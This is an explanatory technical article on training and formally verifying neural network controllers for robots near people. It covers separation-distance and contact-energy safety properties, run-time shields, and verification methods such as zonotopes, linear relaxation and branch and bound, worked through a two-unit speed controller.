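# Training Neural Networks for Robots Near People with Verified Safety Properties

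## Neural networks in robots and what a safety proof covers

Verified training methods produce a neural network together with a mathematical proof that a specified bad event cannot happen. In robotics, the event is usually a collision in a space that people share with a machine, such as a robot arm beside a worker at a bench or an assistant in a home. The University of Edinburgh's *Verified Neural Network Training for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, a project under Jacques Fleuriot and Ram Ramamoorthy, gives "never go past this threshold" and "avoid this region until it is clear" as examples of rules such a robot should obey. Engineers can train a network on these rules, but guaranteeing that the finished network will obey them is much harder.

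### Networks that perceive and networks that act

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and biases. It takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Most verification work assumes that this function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer therefore computes max(0, Wx + b), though the last layer usually leaves out the max. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear, which many verification methods exploit.

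Robots use networks in two roles. A perception model turns sensor data, such as a camera image, into estimates, such as the distance to the nearest person. A controller, which the literature on reinforcement learning calls a policy, turns the robot's observed state into an action. Take a robot that should slow down as a person approaches. If d is the distance to the person in metres and v the commanded speed in metres per second, a controller with two ReLU units is enough:

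v(d) = max(0, d − 0.5) − max(0, d − 1.5)

The robot stands still when the person is within half a metre, speeds up steadily between 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and moves at 1 m/s beyond that.

Engineers find the weights of a realistic controller through training rather than setting them by hand. Training lowers a loss, which is a single number that measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. If an engineer has recorded the speeds that a careful operator chose at various distances, the loss can be the average squared difference between the operator's speed and the network's. Gradient descent computes how the loss L changes with each adjustable number, then moves all of these numbers, written together as θ, a small step in the direction that lowers L. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size, and training repeats it thousands of times.

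In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward after each one, so it needs no recorded answers. Training shifts it towards actions that earn more reward over time. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a controller this way for a simulated six-jointed arm mounted on a table where a person was working. The reward was 0 for reaching a target posture and −1 for every step that did not reach it, so reaching the target sooner gave a higher total reward.

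### Why penalties and trials do not amount to a proof

Penalising collisions during training, with a large negative reward or an extra term in the loss, does not by itself prove that a robot is safe. The loss is an average over the cases that came up in training, so gradient descent can reduce it while leaving a few bad cases. Even a penalty of zero shows only that there were no collisions in the sampled cases. Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, point out that penalising violations at sampled points gives no guarantee beyond those points. They also note that methods which search for violations and feed them back into training can cycle without converging, because fixing one point breaks another.

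In Thumm and Althoff's experiment, a controller without any safeguard caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes when the targets were random. In a harder task, where the person blocked the shortest path, it still collided in about 25% of episodes in the second half of training. A high penalty for collisions brought no improvement. The experiment used only one learning algorithm and one recorded human movement. Thumm and Althoff acknowledge that other constrained training methods reach very low violation rates, but even with those methods some violations still occur.

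Testing the finished controller can put a statistical bound on its collision probability. If the controller completes n trials without a collision, and the trials are independent and match the conditions the robot will meet in use, then the true collision probability p is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence, because the chance of n clean trials, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% at about that value. A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a collision rate of up to about one in 330 encounters, which is poor assurance for a machine that passes people all day. Matching the conditions of use is also a demanding requirement. If no child ran towards the robot during the trials, the bound does not apply to encounters with running children.

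Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, compared random testing with a systematic search for failures. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and the prototype they studied uses 45 small neural networks to choose turn commands. They ran random simulated encounters in batches of 1.5 million, with a hundred batches for each of two situations. When both aircraft were at the same height, a batch contained 17 near mid-air collisions on average. When the aircraft were also closing in height, the average was 0.07, or about seven failures in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the hundred batches contained none. A tester who ran only one such batch would probably have seen no failures. The systematic search works backwards from collision states to find the encounters that lead to them. It usually found real failures in under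 a minute on a large server, some of them at aircraft speeds far from any at which the random runs had failed.

### What a verifier does

A proof can cover every input in a set, not only those sampled in trials. For the two-unit controller above, one property to prove is that v(d) = 0 for every d between 0 and 0.5. Trials cannot cover all of these distances because there are infinitely many, but a short proof can. For every such d, both d − 0.5 and d − 1.5 are zero or negative, so both max terms are zero, and so is their difference.

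A verifier is a program that tries to construct such arguments for networks too large to analyze by hand. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of the task, which consists of a network, a pre-condition that defines the set of inputs, a post-condition that the output must meet, and a time limit. The verifier can prove the property, produce a counterexample (an input from the set that breaks it), or fail to decide.

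A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case. Safety work can give up completeness but not soundness. The competition's scoring also favours soundness, awarding 10 points for a correct result and none for an undecided one, and deducting 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers also discuss a practical limit on soundness. Many verifiers model the network in exact real numbers, while the network itself runs in rounded computer arithmetic, and the results can differ very close to the boundary of a property.

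Verifiers often save time by working with an over-approximation, a set that contains everything that can happen and possibly more. In the example, if d ranges from 1.5 to 3, the first max term lies between 1 and 2.5 and the second between 0 and 1.5. A crude verifier that treats the two terms as unrelated computes a speed range of −0.5 to 2.5 m/s, although the true speed is always 1 m/s. This range is enough to prove that the robot never exceeds 3 m/s, but not to determine whether it stays within a limit of 1.2 m/s, which it does. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. Tighter ranges are possible but require more computation.

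### Three places where a proof can attach

Researchers use the phrase "provably safe" for claims about quite different things. A proof can cover the code of the training loss, the trained network in its closed loop, or a safeguard that runs beside the network.

**The training loss.** Someone who turns a rule such as "always stay 10 cm away from this point" into a loss can make a mistake in the mathematics or in the program, and the network then trains towards the wrong thing. Chevallier, Smola and colleagues (2025), in *Formally Verified Neurosymbolic Trajectory Learning via Tensor-based Linear Temporal Logic*, removed this source of error for rules about events over time. They defined the loss and its derivative in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and generated the program code from the definitions they had proved correct. Their main theorem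 supports this claim:

*For all rules that the logic can express and all finite recorded paths, if the smoothing that makes the loss differentiable is set to zero, then the loss is zero exactly when the path obeys the rule.*

The theorem does not mention a neural network. It shows that the loss measures the right thing, but leaves open whether training will bring the loss to zero, or keep it there on inputs that training never sampled. Chevallier and colleagues accept that their trained paths may still break a rule slightly, because a second loss, for imitating a demonstration, conflicts with the first.

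**The trained network in closed loop.** Here the weights are final, and the proof covers the controller, the robot and the surroundings as they act on one another over time:

*For all starting states in a stated set, if the robot moves as its model predicts and the person stays within the assumed limits of movement, then the robot never collides with the person.*

A proof about the network alone is weaker than this. The controller above was proved to command a standstill within half a metre of a person. Suppose the arm is moving towards a person at 1 m/s and its brakes can slow it by only 1 m/s each second. The person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, a figure that *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) uses as an example of a top speed for parts of the human body. The controller begins to lower the speed at 1.5 m, as it should. Even under full braking,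 the two meet after about two thirds of a second, with the arm still moving at about 0.34 m/s. The proved property held the whole time, because it covers only the speed the network commands and not how quickly the brakes can slow the arm.

Bak and Tran make the same complaint about research on ACAS Xu, most of which deals with single decisions. A typical property is that the network commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The aircraft can still collide even if the network satisfies this property, because the outcome depends on how the aircraft responds and on what the network commands a few seconds later. In one failure they found, the aircraft was already moving clear of the other's path when the network's commands turned it back into that path.

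A safety proof is more useful, but harder to obtain, when it covers the closed loop of the network and the system it controls. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, explains that the network's output influences its next input, so any slack in an over-approximation grows from step to step. One way to avoid this is induction, which *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses to cover any number of control steps. A sound verifier shows that in every state the system can reach, the network's output stays within a description of permitted control, and a separate proof shows that permitted control keeps the system safe. Closed-loop claims also tend to hold only under narrow conditions. Bak and Tran's proof for ACAS Xu covers only a version that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before the network runs, and it assumes that the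 protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the sensors are perfect and the intruder never turns.

**The run-time safeguard.** The network can also remain unproved. A shield, a separate program that checks each proposed action and overrides any it cannot prove safe, then carries the guarantee. Thumm and Althoff built one for their arm. Every four milliseconds it checks that the arm can still brake to a standstill before a person could reach it, and if the check fails, the arm carries out the last braking movement that passed. Their claim has roughly this form:

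*For all actions that the network may propose, if the arm starts at rest and follows its planned path, no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s and the sensors locate every joint within a known error, then the arm has stopped before any contact with a person.*

The shielded arm caused no dangerous collisions in the same simulations in which the unprotected controller kept colliding. About 10% of the episodes with random targets ended with the simulated person walking into the stationary arm, which the safety property permits. Shields are attractive because their proofs do not depend on what the network has learned. *SHARP* (2021), which treats the robot and the human as one joint system, lets the robot run any controller until the next state could leave the safe set. Xiang, Musau and colleagues (2018), in *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey*, called it unrealistic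 to expect that anyone will ever verify every part of an autonomous system, so they rated run-time monitoring among the most promising approaches. The guarantee holds only while the shield is in place, because the network itself remains unproved.

### The order of the work

A project that aims at a proof about the trained network has five stages. The engineers *specify* the safety property, including the set of starting states and the limits on how people move. They *bound* what the network and the robot can do from those states. They *train* the network, preferably with the bounds as part of the loss, which makes the result easier to verify. They *check* the final weights with a sound verifier, and must repeat the check if the weights change. They *deploy* the network only after this check, on a robot whose brakes, sensors and timing must match the model in the proof, often with a shield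 for cases the proof leaves out.

The stages overlap in practice. Chung and Kousik run the check during training and stop once an exact test confirms that no input in the set leads to the forbidden region. They report results for networks of up to 240 neurons. Engineers can also revise the specification after a failed check. Bak and Tran, for example, got their proof only after narrowing the range of speeds.

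## Stating the safety property for a robot near a person

A verifier cannot check the instruction "do not hurt anyone", because it contains nothing a program can measure. Engineers have to replace it with a condition on positions, speeds or energies. They can forbid all contact with a person, allow contact only while the robot is stationary, or allow contact while it is moving as long as the force or energy stays below an injury limit. This choice determines which tasks the robot can do and what the engineers must know about the people around it.

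### No contact, no moving contact, or no harmful contact

A ban on all contact is easy to state and needs no data on injuries, but the robot cannot prevent every contact by itself. People can walk into an arm that is standing still, as in Thumm and Althoff's simulations, and an arm on a fixed base cannot always back away. Proving that no contact will occur therefore requires a fence or a strong assumption about how people behave. The ban also rules out handing someone a part, guiding the arm by hand and most work at a shared bench.

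A safety property can forbid a moving robot from touching a person. *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, by Beckert, Pereira and Althoff, calls this the stationary criterion, which requires that at every moment either the robot's body is outside all the space a person could occupy or its joints are at rest. The criterion covers only what the robot can control, so it still holds if a person runs into the stopped arm and gets hurt. It needs no injury data, so it suits heavy arms and sharp tools. *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, by Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, lists a risk of clamping, high inertia and a lack of collision sensing as reasons to forbid contact in motion. Under this criterion, the arm can still hand over a part if it holds still while the person takes it, but it cannot carry a load together with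 someone or keep working while somebody's hands are close by.

An injury limit permits the closest cooperation, including work in which the robot's arm and a person's hand touch repeatedly. To use one, engineers must know which body part the robot could hit, the shape of the tool, and how much impact that body part can take. The limit rules out fast movement near the face and allows a sharp tool to move only very slowly where it could trap a hand against a table. In industrial standards, *speed and separation monitoring* means keeping enough distance for the robot to stop, and *power and force limiting* means keeping contact below a limit.

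### The protective separation distance

To stop before contact, a robot must begin braking while the person is still far enough away. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gave a formula for this distance in ISO/TS 15066, its 2016 technical specification on collaborative robots. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, reproduce it as

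S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the robot takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², and the last three terms add up to 0.1 m. An arm moving at v metres per second takes v/5 seconds to brake to a stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, a simplification that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* also uses.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example (m) |
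|---|---|---|
| S_h | distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + v/5) = 0.16 + 0.32v |
| S_r | distance the robot covers while it reacts | 0.1v |
| S_s | distance the robot covers while it brakes | (v/2) × (v/5) = 0.1v² |
| C | distance a body part can reach into the sensed area before the sensor detects it | with Z_d and Z_r, 0.1 |
| Z_d | uncertainty in the person's position | included above |
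| Z_r | uncertainty in the robot's position | included above |

The sum is

S(v) = 0.26 + 0.42v + 0.1v²

An arm moving at 0.25 m/s needs a gap of about 0.37 m, at 1 m/s it needs 0.78 m, and at 2 m/s it needs 1.5 m. At 1 m/s, the person's own movement accounts for 0.48 m of the total. Faster sensing and stronger brakes therefore help mainly by giving the person less time to approach. The safety property is now a statement that a program can check:

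*Whenever the robot moves at speed v, the gap between the robot and the nearest person is at least S(v).*

The two-unit controller from the previous section commands speeds that satisfy this inequality. Between 0.5 m and 1.5 m it commands v = d − 0.5, and S(d − 0.5) is always smaller than d. Beyond 1.5 m it commands 1 m/s, which requires a gap of only 0.78 m. However, the property applies to the arm's actual speed. With the weak brakes of the earlier collision example, the required gap at 1 m/s is 2.46 m by the same calculation. That arm did not begin to slow until 1.5 m, so it violated the property well before the collision.

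The property is also stricter than a rule for when to brake. A robot that begins its stop when the gap has shrunk to S(v) comes to rest with 0.1 m to spare, but it violates the property before it stops. If the arm is moving at 1 m/s, the gap shrinks from 0.78 m to 0.52 m during the reaction time, before the arm starts to slow. To satisfy the property against a person who keeps approaching at 1.6 m/s, the controller must order full braking by the time the gap has shrunk to 1.04 m.

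The formula's accuracy depends on the numbers that engineers put into it. For a system that does not measure how fast people move, *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) uses 1.6 m/s at separations above half a metre and 2.0 m/s below. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the lower figure as a walking speed and the higher one as a speed for the upper limbs. The worked example uses 1.6 m/s throughout, which makes it slightly lenient when the arm moves slowly. With an assumed human speed of 2.0 m/s, a slow arm would need 0.30 m instead of 0.26 m.

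The reaction time must be the longest that can occur, not the average. It must include the monitor's delays as well as the robot's, because the monitor is, as Marvel and Norcross (2016) describe it in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, an external observer system integrated into the workcell. Bricher and Müller measured the delay of their camera system by having the robot controller flash a light bulb and timing how long the robot took to slow down. The longest delays occurred when the bulb flashed just after the camera had captured an image, because the system then had to do most of its processing twice.

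### The formula's place in the 2025 standard

Most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 are now in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2. Its Annex L, on the separation distance, is normative, so an installation must follow it to conform. Annex M, on contact limits, is informative, meaning it offers guidance. The Robot Report notes that Part 1, which covers the robot itself, also took in material from ISO/TS 15066. ISO's online catalogue (2025) describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new edition, so engineers may come across both. Anyone who claims conformity with the 2025 standard should use the separation distance formula from Annex L.

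The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be verified as collaborative. The application includes the tool, the workpiece and the task program, and a change to any of them can invalidate a proof even if the arm and its network stay the same. The standard covers workplaces where the operators are working adults and the public has no free access. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) also excludes medical uses and the healthcare of a person from the standard's scope. Engineers of a home or care robot can still prove that it keeps the distance S(v), but they cannot cite this standard as evidence that the distance is adequate.

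### Computing where a person could be

S(v) represents the separation between the robot and the person as a single distance. A real arm has several links and a person has limbs, so a verifier compares volumes instead. It computes a human occupancy set, which is all the space the person's body could occupy within a given time, and checks whether the moving robot can enter it.

Beckert and colleagues build this set from capsules. A capsule contains every point within a fixed radius of a line segment, so it looks like a cylinder with rounded ends. They put capsules of radius 0.3 m around the head and torso, and capsules of radius 0.1 m around each upper arm and forearm. If no part of the body moves faster than 1.6 m/s, then after t seconds the whole body lies inside the same capsules with 1.6t added to every radius. The robot arm in the example takes 0.3 s to react and stop from 1 m/s. In that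 time, the radius of the forearm capsule grows from 0.1 m to 0.58 m. This growth of 0.48 m is the term S_h applied in every direction.

A speed limit alone gives a set that is too large at first, because a hand at rest cannot reach full speed at once. A limit on acceleration gives a better estimate for these first moments. A point at position p with velocity u and acceleration of at most a must lie within ½at² of p + ut after t seconds. If a were 10 m/s², a hand at rest could move 5 cm in a tenth of a second, whereas the speed limit alone would allow 16 cm. After about a third of a second the speed limit is tighter, and over longer times the length of the arm limits the hand's reach.

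Beckert and colleagues use all three kinds of limit to model every movement a person could make near a robot. The exact set of these movements is impossible to compute, and even an approximation that combines the limits takes too long to compute while the robot is operating. They therefore compute a separate over-approximation from each limit, and the robot's movement is safe if the robot stays clear of at least one of them.

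The robot's own motion needs the same treatment. The end of a link follows a curve, but if its acceleration never exceeds α, it strays at most αT²/8 over T seconds from the straight line between its start and end points. Beckert and colleagues widen the robot's capsules by this amount. Two capsules do not touch if the distance between their centre lines is greater than the sum of their radii, and a computer can check this in every control cycle.

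### A strong guarantee for expected motion, a weaker one for any motion

People can move faster than 1.6 m/s, and Pereira and Althoff had shown in earlier work that extreme arm movements go beyond what the ISO figure allows. A proof based on that figure does not cover such movements, but a proof that covers every physically possible movement can leave the robot unable to work. Beckert and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) dealt with this by proving two properties at once:

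- *Expected motion:* if no part of the person moves faster than 1.6 m/s, the robot is at rest before the person can reach it.
- *Any motion:* however the person moves, every point on the robot that the person could reach is moving no faster than a chosen limit, v_max.

Before each short movement, the planner checks that movement together with a stop that would follow it. To cover the person's expected motion, it must predict that motion until the robot is at rest. To cover any motion the person could make, it needs to predict only until the whole robot has slowed to v_max, which happens sooner. This shorter prediction makes covering any motion practical, because the set of possible motions grows very quickly with time.

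The ISO standard of the time limited only the speed of the tool centre point, a reference point on the tool, to 0.25 m/s in its reduced-speed mode. A person can collide with any part of the arm, so the planner finds the fastest point on every link. It describes each link's movement at each instant as a rotation about an axis combined with a slide along that axis, so the point furthest from the axis moves fastest.

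The team tested the planner on a six-jointed Schunk arm doing a pick-and-place routine, while six motion-capture cameras tracked markers on the person. When the arm had to be at rest before any physically possible contact, the person had to stay two to three metres away to avoid slowing it down. When the planner considered only expected motion, the arm worked well, but if the person moved faster than 1.6 m/s, it was no longer clear that the arm had stopped in time. With both properties, and v_max set first to 0.25 m/s and then to 0.1 m/s, the stop-before-contact condition governed the arm most of the time, and the other condition slowed it when the person was close. These trials show that the method runs on a real arm, but Beckert and colleagues report no comparison of working speeds across repeated trials.

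Pereira and colleagues later ran user trials over three non-consecutive days, comparing a stop-before-contact planner with a robot that stopped whenever someone entered a fixed zone. Their planner cut stoppage time by 36%. Users also came to understand the robot's movements better over the trials with the planner, but not with the fixed zone.

### Limiting the energy of contact

Limiting the robot's speed does not by itself limit the harm, because a heavy arm or a sharp tool can injure someone at a speed that would be harmless for a light, blunt one. *SARA shield*, the run-time safeguard in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, limits kinetic energy instead. It also distinguishes constrained contact, which clamps a body part, from unconstrained contact, in which the person can move away. The developers cite tests in which it took impact speeds 5 to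 20 times higher to cause critical skin injuries in unconstrained contact. For every robot link, body part and interval of time, the shield accepts a planned movement if one of these conditions holds:

- the space the link could occupy does not overlap the space the body part could occupy;
- contact is possible but clamping is not, and the link's energy is below the limit for unconstrained contact;
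- clamping is possible, and the link's energy is below the limit for constrained contact.

If none holds, the arm falls back on its last verified stop.

The shield can rule out clamping against a table, for example, if the body part cannot reach the table in time, if the gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part (using the 95th percentile of human body dimensions), or if every point on the link is moving away from the relevant faces of the table. The shield must consider every point because part of a turning link may approach the table even while the nearest point moves away. It applies similar checks to pairs of robot links that could trap a hand between them.

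The limits depend strongly on the shape of the tool, as these examples in joules show:

| Body part | Blunt tool, either type of contact | Edged tool, unconstrained | Edged tool, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

In one of the team's experiments, the arm acted at the point of contact like a mass of about 4.3 kg. Since kinetic energy is ½mv², an arm with this effective mass and an edged tool would stay within the energy limits at speeds up to about 0.42 m/s for a free hand and 0.1 m/s for a trapped hand. At the standard's reduced speed of 0.25 m/s, the arm would carry about 0.13 J, which exceeds the limit for the face and is more than six times the limit for a trapped hand.

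The developers recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, and simulated the arm's response to their movements. With a blunt tool and SARA shield, the arm covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered without a safeguard. It covered 82.3% when the shield treated every contact as clamping, 59.2% when the arm had to stop before contact, and 6.8% when it stopped whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base. The people had made these movements beside a stationary robot. In a further trial beside a moving robot, the arm covered 93.7% of the path with SARA shield and 55.9% when it had to stop before contact.

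The team also measured forces for 20 combinations of tool shape and body part, five times each, and no force exceeded its limit. In another test, the arm struck pendulums of six different masses and never transferred more energy than the shield allowed.

These results support the claim that the shield keeps contact energy below the chosen limits. The medical evidence on whether those limits prevent injury is uneven. For instance, in unconstrained contact, the framework allows 2.0 J from a wedge-shaped tool on a hand but only 0.49 J from a blunt one. The blunt limit comes from the ISO standard and the wedge limit from separate tests of skin damage, so the two may be based on different kinds of harm. The developers also had to assume that human skin resembles the dew claws used in those tests.

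The proof has two further gaps. It assumes that people do not actively move into a harmful contact, so it does not count the energy of a hand swung into the tool. The energy limits also cover only the initial impact. A lasting squeeze requires a separate response, and the team used a force sensor and a stop within 100 ms.

### What "for all" must cover

Even a precise inequality is not yet a full specification, because it does not fix the cases in which it must hold. For the separation property, a full version looks like this:

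*For all starting states in a set X₀, all sensor errors up to δ, all disturbances in a set W, all human motions in a set H and all times t from 0 to T, either the robot is at rest or the gap at time t is at least S(v(t)).*

X₀ must exclude starting states from which no controller could satisfy the property. If the arm starts at 1 m/s with a gap of exactly 0.78 m and the person keeps approaching, the property fails at once because the arm cannot slow down during the first tenth of a second. Thumm and Althoff's shield requires the arm to start from rest, which avoids this problem.

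The controller acts on the measured gap, not the true one, so if the measurement can be wrong by 5 cm, the proof must cover every reading within 5 cm of the true gap. SARA shield also needs a limit on how old a measurement can be, because the person keeps moving while the data are being sent. Counting an error in both Z_d and the proof's range of readings makes the robot slower than necessary, but if the engineers leave it out of both, the proof does not apply to the real robot.

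The disturbances in W cover the difference between the movement the controller commands and the movement the arm makes. A heavier workpiece may lengthen the braking distance, and the motors never follow a planned path exactly. SARA shield's proof assumes a known bound on this tracking error and enlarges the robot's occupancy set to match.

The definition of H must include how fast people can move, which body parts the proof covers and how many people can be present. The controller has to succeed against every motion in H without knowing which one will come next, so the proof does not depend on predicting what a person intends to do. A smaller H makes the proof easier and lets the robot move faster, but the guarantee covers fewer real encounters.

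The property must also hold between control steps. At a closing speed of 2.6 m/s, the gap shrinks by about a centimetre in four milliseconds, so a proof that covers only the instants when the controller acts can miss a violation. The horizon T can be a few seconds or unlimited. The TUM planners get an unlimited guarantee from short predictions because they allow only movements that end in a verified stop, and a robot at rest satisfies the property while it stays at rest. Rules about the order of events, such as "avoid this region until it is clear", need temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time.

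"At rest" also needs a definition, because a real arm may keep vibrating slightly after it has stopped. *Safe Stopping Distances and Times in Industrial Robotics* treats remaining movement of less than 1 mm, at less than 1 mm/s, as irrelevant to safety. If a specification required a speed of exactly zero, an arm that is practically still could fail it.

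## Computing what a network and its robot can do

To check such a specification, a verifier first bounds what the network can command from any state in a set, and then bounds what the robot can do under those commands. The two-unit speed controller is small enough to follow both steps by hand. Let u(d) be the speed it commands at distance d, so that v can go on meaning the arm's actual speed:

u(d) = ReLU(d − 0.5) − ReLU(d − 1.5)

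Suppose the person is between 1.4 m and 1.8 m away, and the engineers want to prove that the command never exceeds 1.0 m/s. This is true because the command rises from 0.9 to 1.0 m/s between 1.4 m and 1.5 m and stays at 1.0 m/s beyond that. A real controller has too many inputs to check this on a graph, so a verifier passes the whole set of possible inputs through the network layer by layer.

### Intervals, zonotopes and linear relaxations

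The simplest method keeps a lower limit l and an upper limit h for every number in the network. A layer's matrix W and biases b turn these limits into

lower = W⁺l + W⁻h + b  and  upper = W⁺h + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights, W⁻ contains the negative ones, and zeros fill the other places. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. In the example, the first unit lies between 0.9 and 1.3. The input to the second unit lies between −0.1 and 0.3, so its output lies between 0 and 0.3. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a command between 0.6 and 1.3 m/s, and the proof fails.

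This failure comes from the interval method and is not evidence of a fault in the controller. Like the crude verifier described earlier, the method ignores that both units depend on the same d, so the figure of 1.3 combines the first unit's value at 1.8 m with the second unit's value at 1.5 m or less.

A zonotope keeps track of this dependence. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a centre c and a matrix G whose columns, the generators, are direction vectors:

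Z = {c + Ge : every entry of e lies between −1 and 1}

A linear layer maps this set exactly to the zonotope with centre Wc + b and generators WG. To find the limits of one coordinate, the verifier sums the absolute values in that coordinate's row of G, then adds the sum to the centre's value and subtracts it from the same value.

ReLU leaves a coordinate unchanged if its whole range is positive and sets it to zero if the whole range is negative. If the range includes both signs, the unit is *unstable*, and a zonotope cannot follow the bend. The verifier then encloses the bend in a sloping band, with a new variable e′ between −1 and 1 for the position within the band:

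ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe′,  with λ = h/(h − l) and μ = −λl/2

In the example, d = 1.6 + 0.2e. The calculation takes three steps:

- The first unit is stable and equals 1.1 + 0.2e.
- The second unit is unstable, with l = −0.1 and h = 0.3, so λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.0375. Its output is 0.1125 + 0.15e + 0.0375e′.
- The difference is u = 0.9875 + 0.05e − 0.0375e′, which lies between 0.9 and 1.075 m/s.

Most of the error is gone because the two terms in e partly cancel. The remaining excess of 0.075 m/s equals the height of the band around the second unit, so the user can tell from this failure which unit to treat more precisely.

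Linear relaxation replaces the band with two separate lines, which need not be parallel. For an unstable unit,

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

for any slope α between 0 and 1. To find the highest possible command, the verifier puts the lower line in place of the second unit. This gives u ≤ (d − 0.5) − α(d − 1.5), which is at most 1.3 − 0.3α over the whole range of distances. With α = 0 the result is as weak as the interval bound, and with α = 0.75 it matches the zonotope. With α = 1 it is exactly 1.0, which proves the property.

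The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led at the University of Illinois, uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes. But in a large network, each slope has to work for every input in the set, so the bounds are usually still somewhat loose.

### Exact encodings and branch and bound

A verifier can also describe each unstable unit exactly, using a variable a that is either 0 or 1. The output y of the unit must satisfy

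y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ ha,  y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, these conditions force y to be 0 and z to be at most 0. If a = 1, they force y to equal z. Maximizing the command under such constraints is a mixed-integer program, a kind of optimization problem for which commercial solvers exist. In the example, both values of a give a maximum of 1.0 m/s.

Hybrid zonotopes, the sets that Chung and Kousik used in training, build the same choice into the set itself. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, write one as

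{c + Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ : Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b},

where the entries of ξᶜ range from −1 to 1 and each entry of ξᵇ is either −1 or 1. Such a set can bend where a ReLU bends, so it can represent the network's output exactly. The cost rises with the number of two-valued entries. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user cap that number, and their method replaces some of the unstable units with looser convex shapes to stay under the cap.

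Exactness has a price in any encoding. Thirty unstable units allow about a billion combinations of on and off, and computing the exact output set of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Branch and bound tries to examine only the combinations that matter. It works as follows:

1. Bound the output over the whole set. If the bound proves the property, stop.
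2. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by cutting the input range or by treating an unstable unit as positive in one half and negative in the other.
3. Bound each half, discard any half in which the property now holds, and split the rest again.
4. Stop when nothing is left, when a real violation turns up, or when time runs out.

In the example, the natural place to split is 1.5 m, where the second unit's input changes sign. Below 1.5 m the second unit outputs zero, and all the methods give a range of 0.9 to 1.0. Above 1.5 m both units are stable, so the zonotope's terms in e cancel and the command is exactly 1.0. Interval arithmetic still does not account for both units depending on the same d, so it gives 0.7 to 1.3 there.

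| Method | Range before the split (m/s) | Range after the split (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.6 to 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Zonotope | 0.9 to 1.075 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| Linear relaxation with the best slopes | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| True range | 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

In the second interval failure, unlike the first, no unstable unit remains, so splitting units further cannot help. The user has to cut the input range more finely or change the method. On a piece of width w beyond 1.5 m, intervals give an upper limit of 1 + w. Six pieces are enough to prove a limit of 1.05 m/s, but no number of pieces can prove a limit of 1.0 m/s. Checking six pieces takes little computation because there is only one input. With twelve inputs, cutting each range into six would produce more than two billion boxes.

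α,β-CROWN combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. The β refers to a method from *Beta-CROWN* (2021) that adds the sign of each split unit to the bound calculation. After a split it updates the limits of the split unit and leaves the other intermediate limits as they were, which makes each bound looser but lets the program examine many more branches. CORA, from TUM, pushes batches of zonotopes through the network on a graphics processor and splits both inputs and units. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets, which resemble zonotopes but put linear constraints on the coefficients. According to Ladner and colleagues, who report on the 2026 VNN-COMP competition, NNV first searches for violations by simulation, then tries coarse bounds, and computes the exact set only if those fail.

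### Proved, violated or unknown

Each of a verifier's three possible answers needs a different response. The user can rely on an answer of *proved* only if the verifier is sound. The competition's file format describes the violation rather than the property, so a tool reports "unsat" for a proof (no violation exists) and "sat" for a counterexample.

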